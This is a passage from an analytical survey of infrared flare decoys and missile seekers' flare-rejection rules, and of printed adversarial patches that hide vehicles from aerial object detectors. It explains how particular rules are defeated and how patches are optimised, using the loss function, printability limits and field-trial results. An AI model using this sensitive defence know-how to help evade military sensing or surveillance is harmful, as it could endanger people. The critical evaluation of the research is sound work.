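To exploit this, a flare has to become bright while it is still very close to the aircraft, and then stay close. This conflicts with lighting slowly to defeat the brightness rule. A flare that lights quickly enough for a narrow view produces the jump in brightness that triggers the other rules, while one that lights slowly may leave the view before it is bright. The two rules are therefore harder to defeat together, although each is fairly easy to defeat alone.

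### Comparing two wavelength bands

Hot objects emit a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths than cooler ones do. By Wien's law, the wavelength at which an ideal emitter is brightest is inversely proportional to its absolute temperature. A two-colour seeker measures the energy in a short and a long wavelength band and compares them. A flare much hotter than an engine emits too much energy in the short band, relative to the long one, to match an aircraft.

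The ratio between the two bands is more useful than brightness because it changes little with distance. When the missile halves its distance to an object, the signal in each band becomes about four times as strong, so the ratio stays the same apart from differences in how the air absorbs the two bands.

Suppose an aircraft gives a signal of 1 in the short band and 4 in the long band, in made-up units, while a flare gives 20 and 10. The flare is brighter in both bands, so a seeker that follows brightness will follow the flare. But the ratio of long to short is 4 for the aircraft and 0.5 for the flare. A seeker that measures the two bands separately can discard the source with the low ratio.

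A seeker with a single undivided view receives only the totals, 21 and 14. Their ratio is about 0.67, which looks much like a flare on its own. The seeker can still cancel the flare by subtraction:

D = L − kS

where L and S are the long-band and short-band signals and k is the ratio expected of a flare, here 0.5. The flare contributes 10 − 10 = 0 and the aircraft contributes 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so nearly all of the aircraft's long-band signal survives.

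The subtraction also weakens the signal from every real target, especially those that resemble a flare. Sunlight reflected from an aircraft's skin adds energy mainly at short wavelengths. If it raised the aircraft's short-band signal from 1 to 4, D would fall from 3.5 to 2, and the seeker might fail to detect a faint or distant aircraft. An aircraft with its afterburner lit could be affected similarly, since its exhaust is hotter.

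A spectral flare is designed to defeat this rule by emitting the two bands in roughly the same proportions as an aircraft. If it emits 5 in the short band and 20 in the long, the subtraction leaves 17.5, five times the aircraft's 3.5, and the missile follows the flare. White notes that decoys with a better spectral match usually burn with oxygen from the air, so their brightness varies with speed and altitude. They are also dimmer than conventional flares, so they best suit aircraft that emit little heat.

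Subtraction depends on knowing k in advance. Oh, Doo and colleagues (2000), in *New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers*, proposed estimating it during the engagement. Their algorithm calculates the ratio for the incoming signals, counts how often each value occurs, picks out the flare's value and extracts the target's signal from the mixture. They reported that it removed the effect of flares well under various simulated conditions. An algorithm like this doesn't need an exact figure for each flare in advance, but it must still assume that the flare's ratio differs from the aircraft's.

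### What the two-colour simulations found

Jackman built subtraction into two simulated seekers, one with a spinning disc and one with a conical scan, and ran the same 240 engagements with and without flares. *Modelling a man-portable air-defence (MANPAD) system* (Jackman, Richardson and colleagues, 2011) describes the conical-scan model separately. The table gives the share of engagements in which the aircraft escaped, counting any miss of more than two metres as an escape. The ranges for the transport come from the two positions on the aircraft where flares were released.

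| Aircraft | Seeker | Escapes without flares | Escapes with flares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast jet | Spinning disc, one band | 19% | 100% |
| Fast jet | Spinning disc, two bands | 23% | 38% |
| Fast jet | Conical scan, one band | 11% | 100% |
| Fast jet | Conical scan, two bands | 20% | 34% |
| Transport | Spinning disc, one band | 27% | 100% |
| Transport | Spinning disc, two bands | 17% | 45–63% |
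| Transport | Conical scan, one band | 5% | 100% |
| Transport | Conical scan, two bands | 9% | 27–33% |

The right-hand column shows how much protection the flares lost, and the column beside it shows how the rule affected the missile when there were no flares to reject. For the jet and the conical-scan seeker, escapes without flares rose from 11% to 20%, or about 22 more misses in 240 shots. Jackman attributes the extra misses to the rule always being active. They occurred in long-range head-on engagements, where an aircraft shows little of its engines. As in the threshold example, the seeker made fewer false acceptances but missed more targets.

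Even without flares, the spinning-disc seeker did better against the transport with two bands than with one. But the one-band version received only short wavelengths, which come mostly from the hottest engine parts, while the two-band version worked mainly in a longer band where cooler parts are also visible. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a better choice of wavelength, so it doesn't show that the rule has no drawbacks.

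Chemring Countermeasures, a flare manufacturer, funded the thesis and developed the simulation software. The company had no obvious reason to want a result showing that its standard flares protect aircraft badly against two-colour seekers, so that result is somewhat more believable. The absolute percentages are less trustworthy, because the aircraft were generic models that flew straight and level, and because Jackman says a real two-colour missile would more likely compare ratios than use his subtraction method.

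Jackman's tests were also circular, because he set the filters by simulating the aircraft and the flares separately, then tested them on engagements between the same simulated aircraft and flares. This is close to testing a classifier on its training data. When he tried weaker flares, a much dimmer one protected the jet better than the standard flare in engagements from directly behind, apparently because he had designed the rule around the standard flare. A rule fitted to familiar flares can fail in the same way outside a simulation, as an American test of a Sidewinder against Soviet flares showed in 1987.

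In a captive field test, engineers mount a real seeker on the ground or on an aircraft and point it at a real aircraft releasing real flares. The seeker never flies at the target, so the test cannot reproduce the rapid change in distance that decides many engagements. A simulation includes the closing flight but replaces the aircraft, the flares and the air with models, and White considers checking these models against measurements difficult and never complete.

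Testers also have more to check when a missile has rejection rules. With an early missile, they only had to see whether the track moved to the flare. With a later one, they need to know whether the rule switched on, and whether the track went to a second flare or returned to the aircraft. A missile can ignore a flare because its rule worked or because the flare was too dim to attract any missile, and an outside observer can't tell which happened.

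### Shape in an imaging seeker

An imaging seeker uses an array of detectors where earlier designs had one or a few, so it produces a picture at each moment of tracking. At close range, an aircraft appears as an extended object with a nose, wings and engines, while a conventional flare appears as a bright blob with a trail. The seeker can also apply the older rules to each object separately, checking whether one has suddenly brightened or is falling behind.

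In a typical hand-built scheme, software separates warm regions from the background and measures a few properties of each, such as length-to-width ratio, compactness of outline and average brightness. It then scores how closely each region matches a stored description of an aircraft and tracks the best match. This is automatic target recognition on a small scale, except that an engineer chose the measurements and the description. The first Sidewinders used a very crude version to reject sunlit clouds, testing only whether an object was small.

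Shape is a poor way to tell an aircraft from a flare at long range, where the aircraft fills only a few pixels and looks like a point, as a flare does. An aircraft's apparent shape also changes with the angle of view. Its outline is compact from the front, so a rule that expects a long fuselage or wide wings could reject the aircraft.

A flare can also cover part of the aircraft without resembling it. *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery* (2019) describes a tracker for this case, which matches images against the known layout and heat pattern of an aircraft and checks for changes in the match that suggest a decoy has moved in front. Wu, Zhang and colleagues developed the method on simulated images and tested it on simulated images with decoys and real sequences without them, so the tests included no real infrared images of decoys.

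Flare makers responded to imaging seekers with decoys that release many small pieces, which spread into a large warm cloud instead of a single hot point. The cloud is closer to an aircraft in size and can hide part of the real aircraft's outline. It only needs to score better than the aircraft on the properties the software measures, even if a person wouldn't mistake it for one.

Image processing spread gradually through missiles. Jackman wrote in 2011 that the cost of a good array and of processing its images in real time was still extremely high. The United States had cancelled an imaging version of its shoulder-launched Stinger missile in 2001. An earlier version already had its rejection rules in software, so engineers could change them for new flares without refitting the missile.

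### Neural networks trained to reject flares

The move from hand-built image processing to trained networks was gradual. *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* (d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a support vector machine, an older kind of trained classifier already in operational use. The network performed much better when the viewpoint changed. The researchers, one of whom worked for the missile maker MBDA, trained it on realistic simulated images because no large labelled collection of infrared images of military targets existed.

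Research on flares has also relied on simulation. *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared targets* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes a system halfway between rules and neural networks. It calculates the probability that an object is an aircraft from a set of features, and it learns how those features change from one frame to the next. After training on simulated sequences, it recognised 94% of targets while decoys were present, 3% more than a static version that did not learn those changes.

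A percentage like that may not show which of the two errors a system tends to make. *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) gives its formula, which divides the number of correctly recognised targets by the total number of targets plus the number of decoys mistaken for targets. A system that recognises 950 of 1,000 aircraft and accepts 100 decoys scores 950/1,100, or 86.4%. One that recognises 864 of 1,000 and accepts no decoys also scores 86.4%. The first system misses fewer aircraft but accepts more decoys, a difference that would matter to someone choosing a seeker.

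*Infrared Aircraft Detection Algorithm Based on High-Resolution Feature-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Network* describes a network that labels the individual parts of a partly hidden aircraft, so it can locate the rest of the aircraft from a visible nose or tail. A cloud of decoys then has to hide more of the aircraft to succeed.

The most recent systems are learned versions of the two-colour rule. *Dual-IRDet* (Luo, Ruan and Li, 2026) feeds images from a medium and a long infrared band into separate branches of a network, which learns how to combine them. On simulated images of aircraft and decoys, it reached an average accuracy of 81.8%, 3.3% higher than YOLOv7, a general-purpose object detector from 2022. This result isn't directly comparable with the 94% from 2021, because the two tests used different images and measures.

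In *基于时空谱特征的智能双分支抗干扰识别模型*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) record image sequences in more than two wavelength bands and use a two-branch network that combines shape, change over time and spectrum. They built it to cope with aircraft whose features vary with viewing angle, the same difficulty that limited Jackman's forward swing and the hand-built shape rules.

TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* reports that Chinese researchers claim a small AI model recognises heat signatures resembling those of two American stealth fighters with over 90% accuracy, and that flares do not fool it. The accuracy figure comes from laboratory tests on simulated targets, though press reports can make such results sound like field trials. A simulated signature is only an estimate of an F-35's real one, and no missile had to track it in flight.

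Simulated training images are a reasonable choice when real pictures of missiles approaching flares are scarce and often secret, but they repeat Jackman's circularity on a larger scale. Whoever writes the simulator decides how flares brighten, cool and fall, and if the test images come from the same simulator, a network can score well by learning patterns specific to it. It would be more informative to leave one kind of flare out of the training images and test on it, and more informative still to test on recordings from a captive seeker.

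Even that would measure performance only against flares that already exist. The aircraft's side can search for flares that a particular network accepts, and the same problem defeated many filters for adversarial examples. Flare deployment has also begun to use machine learning. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Decision-Making for Infrared Decoy Deployment*, Mi, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a program by trial and error in a simulator to decide how an aircraft should use its decoys, in place of fixed rules.

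## Testing with the enemy's own hardware: the Atoll trials and the 1987 Sidewinder test

A simulated engagement includes only what its programmers know about the missile and the flare. Around 1970, American engineers knew an unusual amount about the Soviet heat-seeking Atoll missile because it was a close copy of the early Sidewinder. It was also the air-to-air missile they saw most often in communist countries such as North Vietnam, so they had good reason to test whether American flares worked against it.

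### Simulating the Atoll

In *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, Toothman and Loughmiller (1971) used a computer to study how well flares would protect the two Navy fighters. Their earlier studies had shown that hard turning only partly protected a pilot, and flares were the next most readily available defence. The Naval Research Laboratory, where they worked, kept the report secret at first and approved it for public release in 2002.

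They already had a computer model of the Atoll chasing one aircraft. They found that adding a flare could leave the seeker with nothing to steer by, instead of drawing it towards a point between the flare and the aircraft, weighted by brightness, as one would expect. The Atoll's spinning disc carried a checkerboard of segments arranged in rings, and two equally bright sources in neighbouring rings could produce flickers that cancelled each other. The new model therefore calculated this interference first and averaged what remained. One of its formulas came from a study of the American Sidewinder rather than the Atoll.

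The flare's motion came from a single observation. A burning flare tumbles, shrinks and changes shape, which makes its air resistance hard to calculate from theory. But when a falling flare reaches a steady speed, air resistance equals its weight. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so at any other speed v, in air of the same density, the flare slows at

a = g · (v / v₀)²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and v₀ is the steady falling speed. A flare released at ten times its steady falling speed starts to slow at a hundred times g. If another country's flare had a steady falling speed twice as high, it would slow only a quarter as hard and stay near the aircraft for longer. A rejection rule that relies on flares dropping behind depends on this quantity.

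The simulated flares protected the aircraft in most cases, chiefly by drawing the missile away. They sometimes also set off the warhead too early, because the Atoll's fuze responded to heat passing close by. For 39 sets of launch conditions, Toothman and Loughmiller calculated the interval in which releasing a flare would decoy the missile. Every interval included the moment of launch, and a flare released within two seconds of the missile's motor igniting would have worked in 87% of cases. The intervals lasted about three seconds for the shortest-range launches and about nine for the longest.

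A pilot may not see a missile launched from behind, so the researchers concluded that aircraft needed an automatic launch detector to get the full benefit of their flares. Even with a detector, flares would work at some points along the missile's path and fail at others, in an alternating pattern that the researchers thought might be too complex for onboard equipment to calculate.

They called the study exploratory and said they examined most situations only superficially. They used early data for a Navy flare, which later measurements showed to be considerably brighter than those data indicated. They simulated one flare at a time and ignored the damage that pieces of the missile might do after an early explosion. Their favourable conclusion covered only aircraft flying without afterburner.

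### Flying real Atoll seekers behind a bomber

The US Air Force tested real Atolls under a project called Have Cargo. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974) describes flights between December 1970 and February 1971, in which an F-4C fighter carried the guidance units of an Atoll and a Falcon, an American heat-seeking missile. These were captive tests, so neither seeker flew at its target.

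The fighter flew one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber at about 30,000 feet. Once the seekers were tracking, the bomber released one, two or three flares, turned 40 degrees and climbed 500 feet. The fighter flew straight on while its co-pilot watched how the seekers reacted. The mission log lists more than 270 flare tests. In every valid test the flares drew the Atoll's seeker away. They also drew away the Falcon's seeker, except once, when a single flare released at five miles seems to have burned poorly.

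The testers asked readers to consider the test conditions before drawing conclusions from this near-perfect score. The bombers' exhaust was fairly cool, and one flare was about ten times as bright as the whole aircraft in the band the Atoll's seeker detected. A seeker aiming at the brightness-weighted average of the two positions would aim ten-elevenths of the way from the bomber to the flare. In the Falcon's band, the flare was about four times as bright as the aircraft. Both ratios would have been smaller for an aircraft with hotter exhaust.

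The bomber was so faint that the Atoll often could not lock on at five miles, and the fighter had to close to within three and a half to four miles. The testers discarded any flare release made while the Atoll was not tracking. This was reasonable, since a flare cannot draw away a seeker that has no target, but it left far fewer valid Atoll tests at the longer distance.

A separate set of flights in 1969 showed why a real Atoll was worth having even though engineers knew the Sidewinder well. Testers used an infrared jammer against both missiles. The jammer had to be more than twice as bright as the aircraft to work reliably, and even a much brighter one had difficulty when the seeker did not have to turn to follow the target. But the jammer deceived the Atoll more quickly than the Sidewinder, because the Atoll's seeker could turn faster, so testing only the Sidewinder would have led engineers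 to underestimate the jammer's effect on the Atoll.

### The 1987 Sidewinder test

Both Atoll studies paired a Soviet missile with American flares, the combination American pilots expected to encounter. An American missile would have to cope with Soviet flares, which were harder to obtain.

Constant Peg was a secret programme that let American pilots train against Soviet-built MiG fighters in Nevada. By one officer's account, the CIA supplied a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. In 1987 the Americans tested Soviet flares against the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder with a rule for rejecting flares. The missile had ignored American flares and gone straight for the target, but it followed the Soviet ones. The officer recalled that the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the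 same", and that they differed from American flares in burn time, intensity and separation from the aircraft.

Bill Sweetman published this recollection in Aviation Week in 2012. The blog post *USAF MiGs* gives the article's title as "We didn't know what 90 percent of the switches did". Another blog post, *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012), reprints the passage about the flares and credits Sweetman, but does not name the officer, who was very probably John Manclark. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* reports that Manclark oversaw the programme from 1985 to 1987 and gave a speech about it on 31 July, apparently three days before the blog reprinted the passage. The same magazine's *Constant Peg* identifies him as a retired colonel who had commanded the MiG squadron.

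The story is therefore one man's memory of an event 25 years earlier. It doesn't include the number of trials or whether anyone launched a missile or only pointed a seeker at the flares. The officer said the same thing had happened with other weapons that he could not discuss because they were still in service, a claim nobody outside the programme can check. He also said that American simulators of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had never matched the real ones. The story is still plausible, since the three differences he named are properties that rejection rules commonly rely on.

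### The missed shot over Syria in 2017

Commentators recalled the 1987 story thirty years later. On 18 June 2017 a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel, fired an AIM-9X, a much newer Sidewinder with an imaging seeker, at a Syrian Su-22. The Soviet-designed attack aircraft had just dropped bombs near American-backed forces. The missile missed, and Tremel shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile.

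The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* stated as fact that the Su-22's flares had decoyed the missile, but noted that the Pentagon had released no details. Lawrence (2017), in *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?*, summarises a Popular Mechanics article which speculated that engineers had calibrated the missile against American flares and not Soviet ones, and adds that he has no idea how plausible this is. One account gives the distance as half a mile and the other as a mile and a half.

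Tremel described the shot at a meeting of naval aviators that September. Seck's *'A Different Feeling'* (2017) quotes him as saying that the smoke disappeared from his view and that he had "no idea what happened to the missile". According to TWZ's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down*, none of the four pilots on the panel mentioned flares from the Su-22. The only flares they described were those Tremel's aircraft released as a warning during three close passes.

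Business Insider's *US Navy pilot explains how he shot down a Syrian fighter jet* conflicts with this. It reports that Tremel told an interviewer the Syrian jet had released flares and the missile had missed. But it paraphrases him here, so the writer may have added the link between the flares and the miss.

Even if the Syrian pilot did release flares, the missile could have missed for another reason. TWZ's writer called the flare theory unsupported and pointed out that American engineers test Sidewinders against many kinds of decoy. He thought a malfunction more likely, since repeated landings are hard on carrier-based missiles, but no published evidence supports that theory either. The cockpit recording might have helped, but the Navy told TWZ that it could not release it. The cause remains unknown, and the episode does not confirm the 1987 account.

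### Measuring the wrong error rate

An engineer who tests a missile against flares is estimating how often it will follow one in combat. That rate depends on the missile and on the flares it meets:

E = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the chance that the missile follows flares of type 1, and q₁ is the share of type 1 among all the flares it encounters. Suppose a missile follows 1% of American flares and 80% of Soviet ones. A test with only American flares gives an error rate of 1%. If one flare in ten is Soviet, the test gives 8.9%. Against an opponent who carries only Soviet flares, the rate is 80%. Repeating the all-American test ten thousand times would measure the 1% rate very precisely, but the estimate would not move toward 80%.

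As the table shows, the AIM-9P looked reliable in only one pairing, and that was the only pairing American crews did not expect to meet in a war with the Soviet Union.

| Missile | Flares | Expected in that war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoll, simulated | American, simulated | Yes | Usually decoyed, if the timing was right |
| Atoll, real seeker | American | Yes | Decoyed in every valid test |
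| AIM-9P | American | No | Flares ignored |
| AIM-9P | Soviet | Yes | Flares followed |

Engineers also adjust the rule to suit the flares they have, which is partly why the 1% figure is low. Jackman's simulated filters had the same weakness.

The uneven quality of the Soviet flares may have mattered as well as their average properties. In the earlier worked example, decoys had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 15.9% of them passed a threshold of 1. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 while keeping the mean at 0 raises that share to 30.9%. An adaptive adversary would have chosen flares to suit the seeker's rule, but careless manufacturing could raise the pass rate this way without anyone in the Soviet Union knowing how the AIM-9P worked, and nothing in the officer's account suggests that anyone did.

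The equivalent mistake in machine learning is to test a network on data unlike what it will meet in deployment, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. Engineers commonly collect one large set of labelled images, train a network on most of them and test it on the rest, chosen at random. The test images come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images, so a high score shows only that the network can handle more images of that kind. A vehicle detector that scores 95% this way may do much worse on another army's vehicles, in snow, or through a different sensor, and adding more test images from the original collection won't reveal the weakness. The infrared networks that researchers tested only on simulated flares have this problem.

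### Rules that engineers can change without a new missile

Testing with the enemy's flares reveals a weakness but does not fix it. An early heat seeker's rule for rejecting flares was built into its circuitry, so correcting it meant changing components in every missile in storage.

The reprogrammable Stinger made updates easier because its rejection rules are software. Engineers who obtain a new kind of flare can write a revised rule and load it into existing missiles. This addressed the general problem that the AIM-9P illustrates, though it was not necessarily a response to that particular test. Retraining a neural network on new images and installing the updated weights is similar.

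Software can change how large a jump in brightness counts as a flare, how long the seeker waits before it resumes tracking, or which rule takes priority, but it cannot make the detector sense a wavelength band it was not built to receive. If a flare matches an aircraft in everything the sensor measures, the missile needs a new sensor.

A revised rule also needs testing against real aircraft and the older flares. Lowering the brightness threshold to catch flares that light slowly could make the missile abandon a real target it would previously have hit.

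## Printed patches and paint against aerial vehicle detectors

The Soviet flares of 1987 defeated the AIM-9P's rejection rule, although their makers had probably never studied it. An attacker with a copy of a neural network can rely less on luck by using a computer to search for a pattern that the network handles badly. Researchers have tried this against object detectors, the networks that find vehicles in pictures from drones and satellites.

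An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. It reports only the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. If a printed pattern pushes a vehicle's score below the threshold, the detector misses the vehicle.

### How a computer designs a patch

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe how to make a patch that hides cars. The program starts with random colours and pastes the patch onto the cars in several hundred aerial photographs. It runs the detector on each picture, notes the highest score that remains, uses the gradient to shift the patch's colours slightly in the direction that lowers that score, and starts again. The quantity the program minimises is

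L(P) = S(P) + a·N(P) + b·V(P)

where P is the patch and S is the highest remaining score, averaged over the pictures. N measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce, V measures how abruptly the colours change from one point to the next, and a and b set how much each penalty counts.

The smoothness penalty V favours patterns that a camera can still resolve. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the penalty's weight and pasted the resulting patches into test images. The patch lowered the detector's scores by 33% with no penalty, by about 80% with a moderate penalty, and by 47% with a very heavy one, which left the patch almost a single colour.

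The program also varies the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast each time it pastes it, so that the pattern still works when the view changes. But a change that helps in one view can hurt in another, and more of the useful changes cancel out as one patch has to work for more views and vehicles. If making one spot redder would lower the score by 0.03 from directly above but raise it by 0.02 from the side, the average reduction over both views is only 0.005, a sixth of what it would be for a camera that always looked straight down.

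Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect in simulated aerial images. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle, road, building and so on. When they designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, with unrestricted colours, the model failed to outline the vehicle in any of them. A single patch designed for all vehicles, also with unrestricted colours, succeeded in 58% of the same images.

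These are white-box attacks, which assume full access to the detector. Du and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a detector may come from published code, or that an attacker may reverse-engineer a copy. They also regard full access as the worst case for the defender.

### What printing, height and angle take away

A printer can produce only some of the colours a patch can have in an image file. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then designed one patch from the colours the printer could produce and another from ordinary screen colours, keeping every other setting the same.

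The printer's limits did not consistently weaken the attack. Over three runs of each design, the printable patch was clearly stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation models, but clearly weaker against a segmentation model that takes text prompts and against two of four object detectors. Neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the pattern. Both patches appeared in simulated images with their colours intact, so the test doesn't measure how much the attack weakens when a printer changes the colours of a patch designed in screen colours.

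Height does more damage. The number of image pixels that an object covers is roughly

n = f · s / h

where s is the object's size, h is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. The simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used has an f of about 711. With it, a pattern one metre across covers 36 pixels from 20 metres, 18 pixels from 40 metres and 12 pixels from 60 metres. At 60 metres each pixel covers more than 8 centimetres of ground, so a chequerboard of 4-centimetre red and green squares reaches the detector as one muddy colour. No choice of pattern gets around this, because the camera has averaged the detail away before the network receives the picture.

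A roof also looks smaller when viewed at an angle. A flat panel seen from 60 degrees off vertical appears half as long in one direction, so the pattern on it covers half as many pixels.

Both effects were large in the simulations. The table shows the share of vehicles that the segmentation model found in the clean image but failed to outline properly once the decal was added.

| Camera height, looking almost straight down | Vehicles lost | Angle away from vertical, all heights | Vehicles lost |
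|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% | 0–10° | 28.9% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% | 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% | 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% | 60–70° | 0% |

An aircrew can release several kinds of flare together, but a decal on a roof keeps the same pattern whatever height and angle the observer chooses.

### RAND's drone trial

Zhang and colleagues tested the method outdoors in their 2022 RAND study. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open high desert, while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights from ground level to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The Jeep stood in for a valuable military vehicle. Some runs had no patches, and in others the researchers fixed one or more patches to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route.

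They attacked three detectors, one trained on a public collection of overhead imagery, one on a public collection of cars viewed from above, and one on RAND's own pictures of Humvees. They had full knowledge of each model and designed the patches to be printable and to tolerate changes in size. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models.

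The filmed Jeep was harder to hide. At a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped the detectors from drawing one correct box around the Jeep, and in the published example frames two detectors drew two boxes, as if it were two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches no longer worked because the camera didn't record the pattern clearly.

Two boxes in place of one would make a vehicle count wrong but would still direct an analyst to the right spot. The main text gives no success rate for the printed patches, so the size of the effect below 100 feet is unclear. The models were also poorly matched to the scene even without an attack. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert, and the one trained on the public overhead imagery often labelled the Jeep a building. The models did locate the Jeep as an object in most unpatched frames.

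Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker would need patches the size of football fields to deceive aircraft at realistic distances, which rules out using them on moving vehicles. They recommend that defenders run several models, each suited to a different image scale, because a patch that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper by five of the RAND researchers, likewise concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work had suggested.

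### One detection in a hundred frames

Another argument in the RAND study doesn't depend on height. Zhang and colleagues write that even if an attack succeeded 99% of the time, the detector would still correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for good software to track it. They assumed the 99% figure for the sake of argument and did not measure it.

The figure fits video at 30 frames per second. If the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred, the average gap between detections is 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. That average is correct however the detections are distributed. But the conclusion about tracking depends on the detections being spread fairly evenly, which happens only if each frame is close to an independent trial.

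If frames are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for t seconds is 0.99 raised to the power 30t. This is about 5% for ten seconds and about one in 70 million for a minute. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would move about 33 metres on average between detections, which a tracker could easily link.

Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose success depends on the angle, light and background, and that each combination of these lasts ten seconds. A patch that works in 99% of combinations then exposes the vehicle for ten seconds about once every 17 minutes, and the vehicle could travel 10 kilometres between exposures. In the extreme case, with the same 99% success rate, all the exposed frames in an hour come together, and the vehicle is visible for 36 seconds and hidden for the rest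 of the hour.

Linked frames can also work against the attacker. In the RAND trial the patches failed above about 100 feet, so a drone that stayed higher would have found the Jeep in most frames for as long as it stayed there. A drone that changes its height and angle also gets new views faster than a car can. Video therefore helps a moving observer more than a fixed camera whose view the attacker has studied.

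A tracker that relies on one frame in a hundred must accept isolated detections, and some of those will be false. It can sort them by motion, since detections of one real car line up along a plausible path while false ones tend to scatter. This is easier when detections come every few seconds than every 17 minutes.

### Posters on real cars

Du and colleagues' attacks worked better than RAND's, and from greater heights. They printed patches on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. One design was a sheet laid on the car's roof. The other was a set of strips on the ground around the car, so the driver can park inside the pattern without changing the vehicle.

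The table gives the detector's average score for each car with a patch, as a share of its average score without one. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Car and place | Sheet on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | 25–34% | 43% |
| White, side street | 20–29% | 75% |
| Grey, car park | 51% | not tested |
| Blue, car park | 21% | not tested |
| White, car park | 75% | not tested |

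How much these reductions matter depends on the detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5, a patch that leaves 75% of the score lowers it to about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. A patch that leaves 34% lowers the score to about 0.31, and the detector misses it. The defender could recover the car by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but this would produce more false acceptances.

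The roof sheets worked on both moving and parked cars, with the grey car keeping 34% of its score and the white car 29%. RAND's view that a mobile vehicle cannot usefully carry a patch is therefore too sweeping, at least for cameras at these heights. However, the white car kept at most 29% of its score in the street and 75% in the car park. The researchers made a new patch for the car park, but the height, lighting and surroundings also changed, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

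Part of the reduction may come from having any poster on the roof. In digital tests, Du and colleagues also tried patches of random colours, which lowered scores by 29% for the street roofs, 22% for the strips and 51% for the car park roofs. The optimised patches lowered them by 71%, 81% and 88%. No printed random pattern appears in the physical trial. The white car's 25% loss in the car park is smaller than the 51% from random colours in the digital test, so it is no evidence that optimising the pattern helped. The street losses of 66% to 80% for roof sheets are much harder to explain just by having a poster on the roof.

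The footage of the patched cars is also short, since 5,783 frames at 25 frames per second last less than four minutes.

### What the 2026 studies add

Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work with the same type of detector, YOLOv3, a 2018 design. Strips around the car lowered its scores by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof sheet. In the physical results, however, the roof sheet is stronger. Their explanation is that the roof sheet moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground work only if the car, strips and camera line up much as they did in the design images.

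The explanation is reasonable, but the physical evidence for it appears to be the earlier trial's data. The table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, lists the same score ratios and adds up to the same numbers of frames, 2,126 and 5,225. Its only like-for-like comparison of roof and ground comes from two parked cars in sunlight.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* that patterns placed around a target can hide it in real scenes without covering any of it, and that these patterns transfer well between detectors. They present this as the first physical attack of its kind on aerial detection, although Du and colleagues had already filmed cars surrounded by printed strips.

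Besides the drop in scores, Woo and Lee report average precision, which combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. It was 56% on clean street images, 20% with a roof sheet of random colours, and 6% with the optimised sheet. The random sheet alone therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost, or about 72%. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern, but for the roof sheet their own figures suggest that the presence of a sheet was the larger cause.

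Whether weather training helps also depends on the measure used. Like Du and colleagues, Woo and Lee found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the design images made the patches weaker, judging by scores. Judging by average precision, the weather-trained patches were stronger in every comparison.

For every simulated attack, Shrestha and colleagues also placed an unoptimised decal of the same size on the same vehicles. Across four object detectors, the optimised printable decal hid between 2.9% and 5.3% of vehicles, while the plain decal hid between 1.1% and 4.9%. The optimised decal's largest advantage was under 2 percentage points. Segmentation models were more vulnerable, with an advantage of about 13 points on one of the two models the researchers had designed the decal to attack.

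To see how the decal affected the segmentation model, they also estimated which parts of a picture contributed to the model's answer. At most 6% of the contribution came from inside the decal. The decal mostly removed the evidence of a vehicle from the area it covered, which is closer to disguise. A masking signal would have drawn the model's response to itself.

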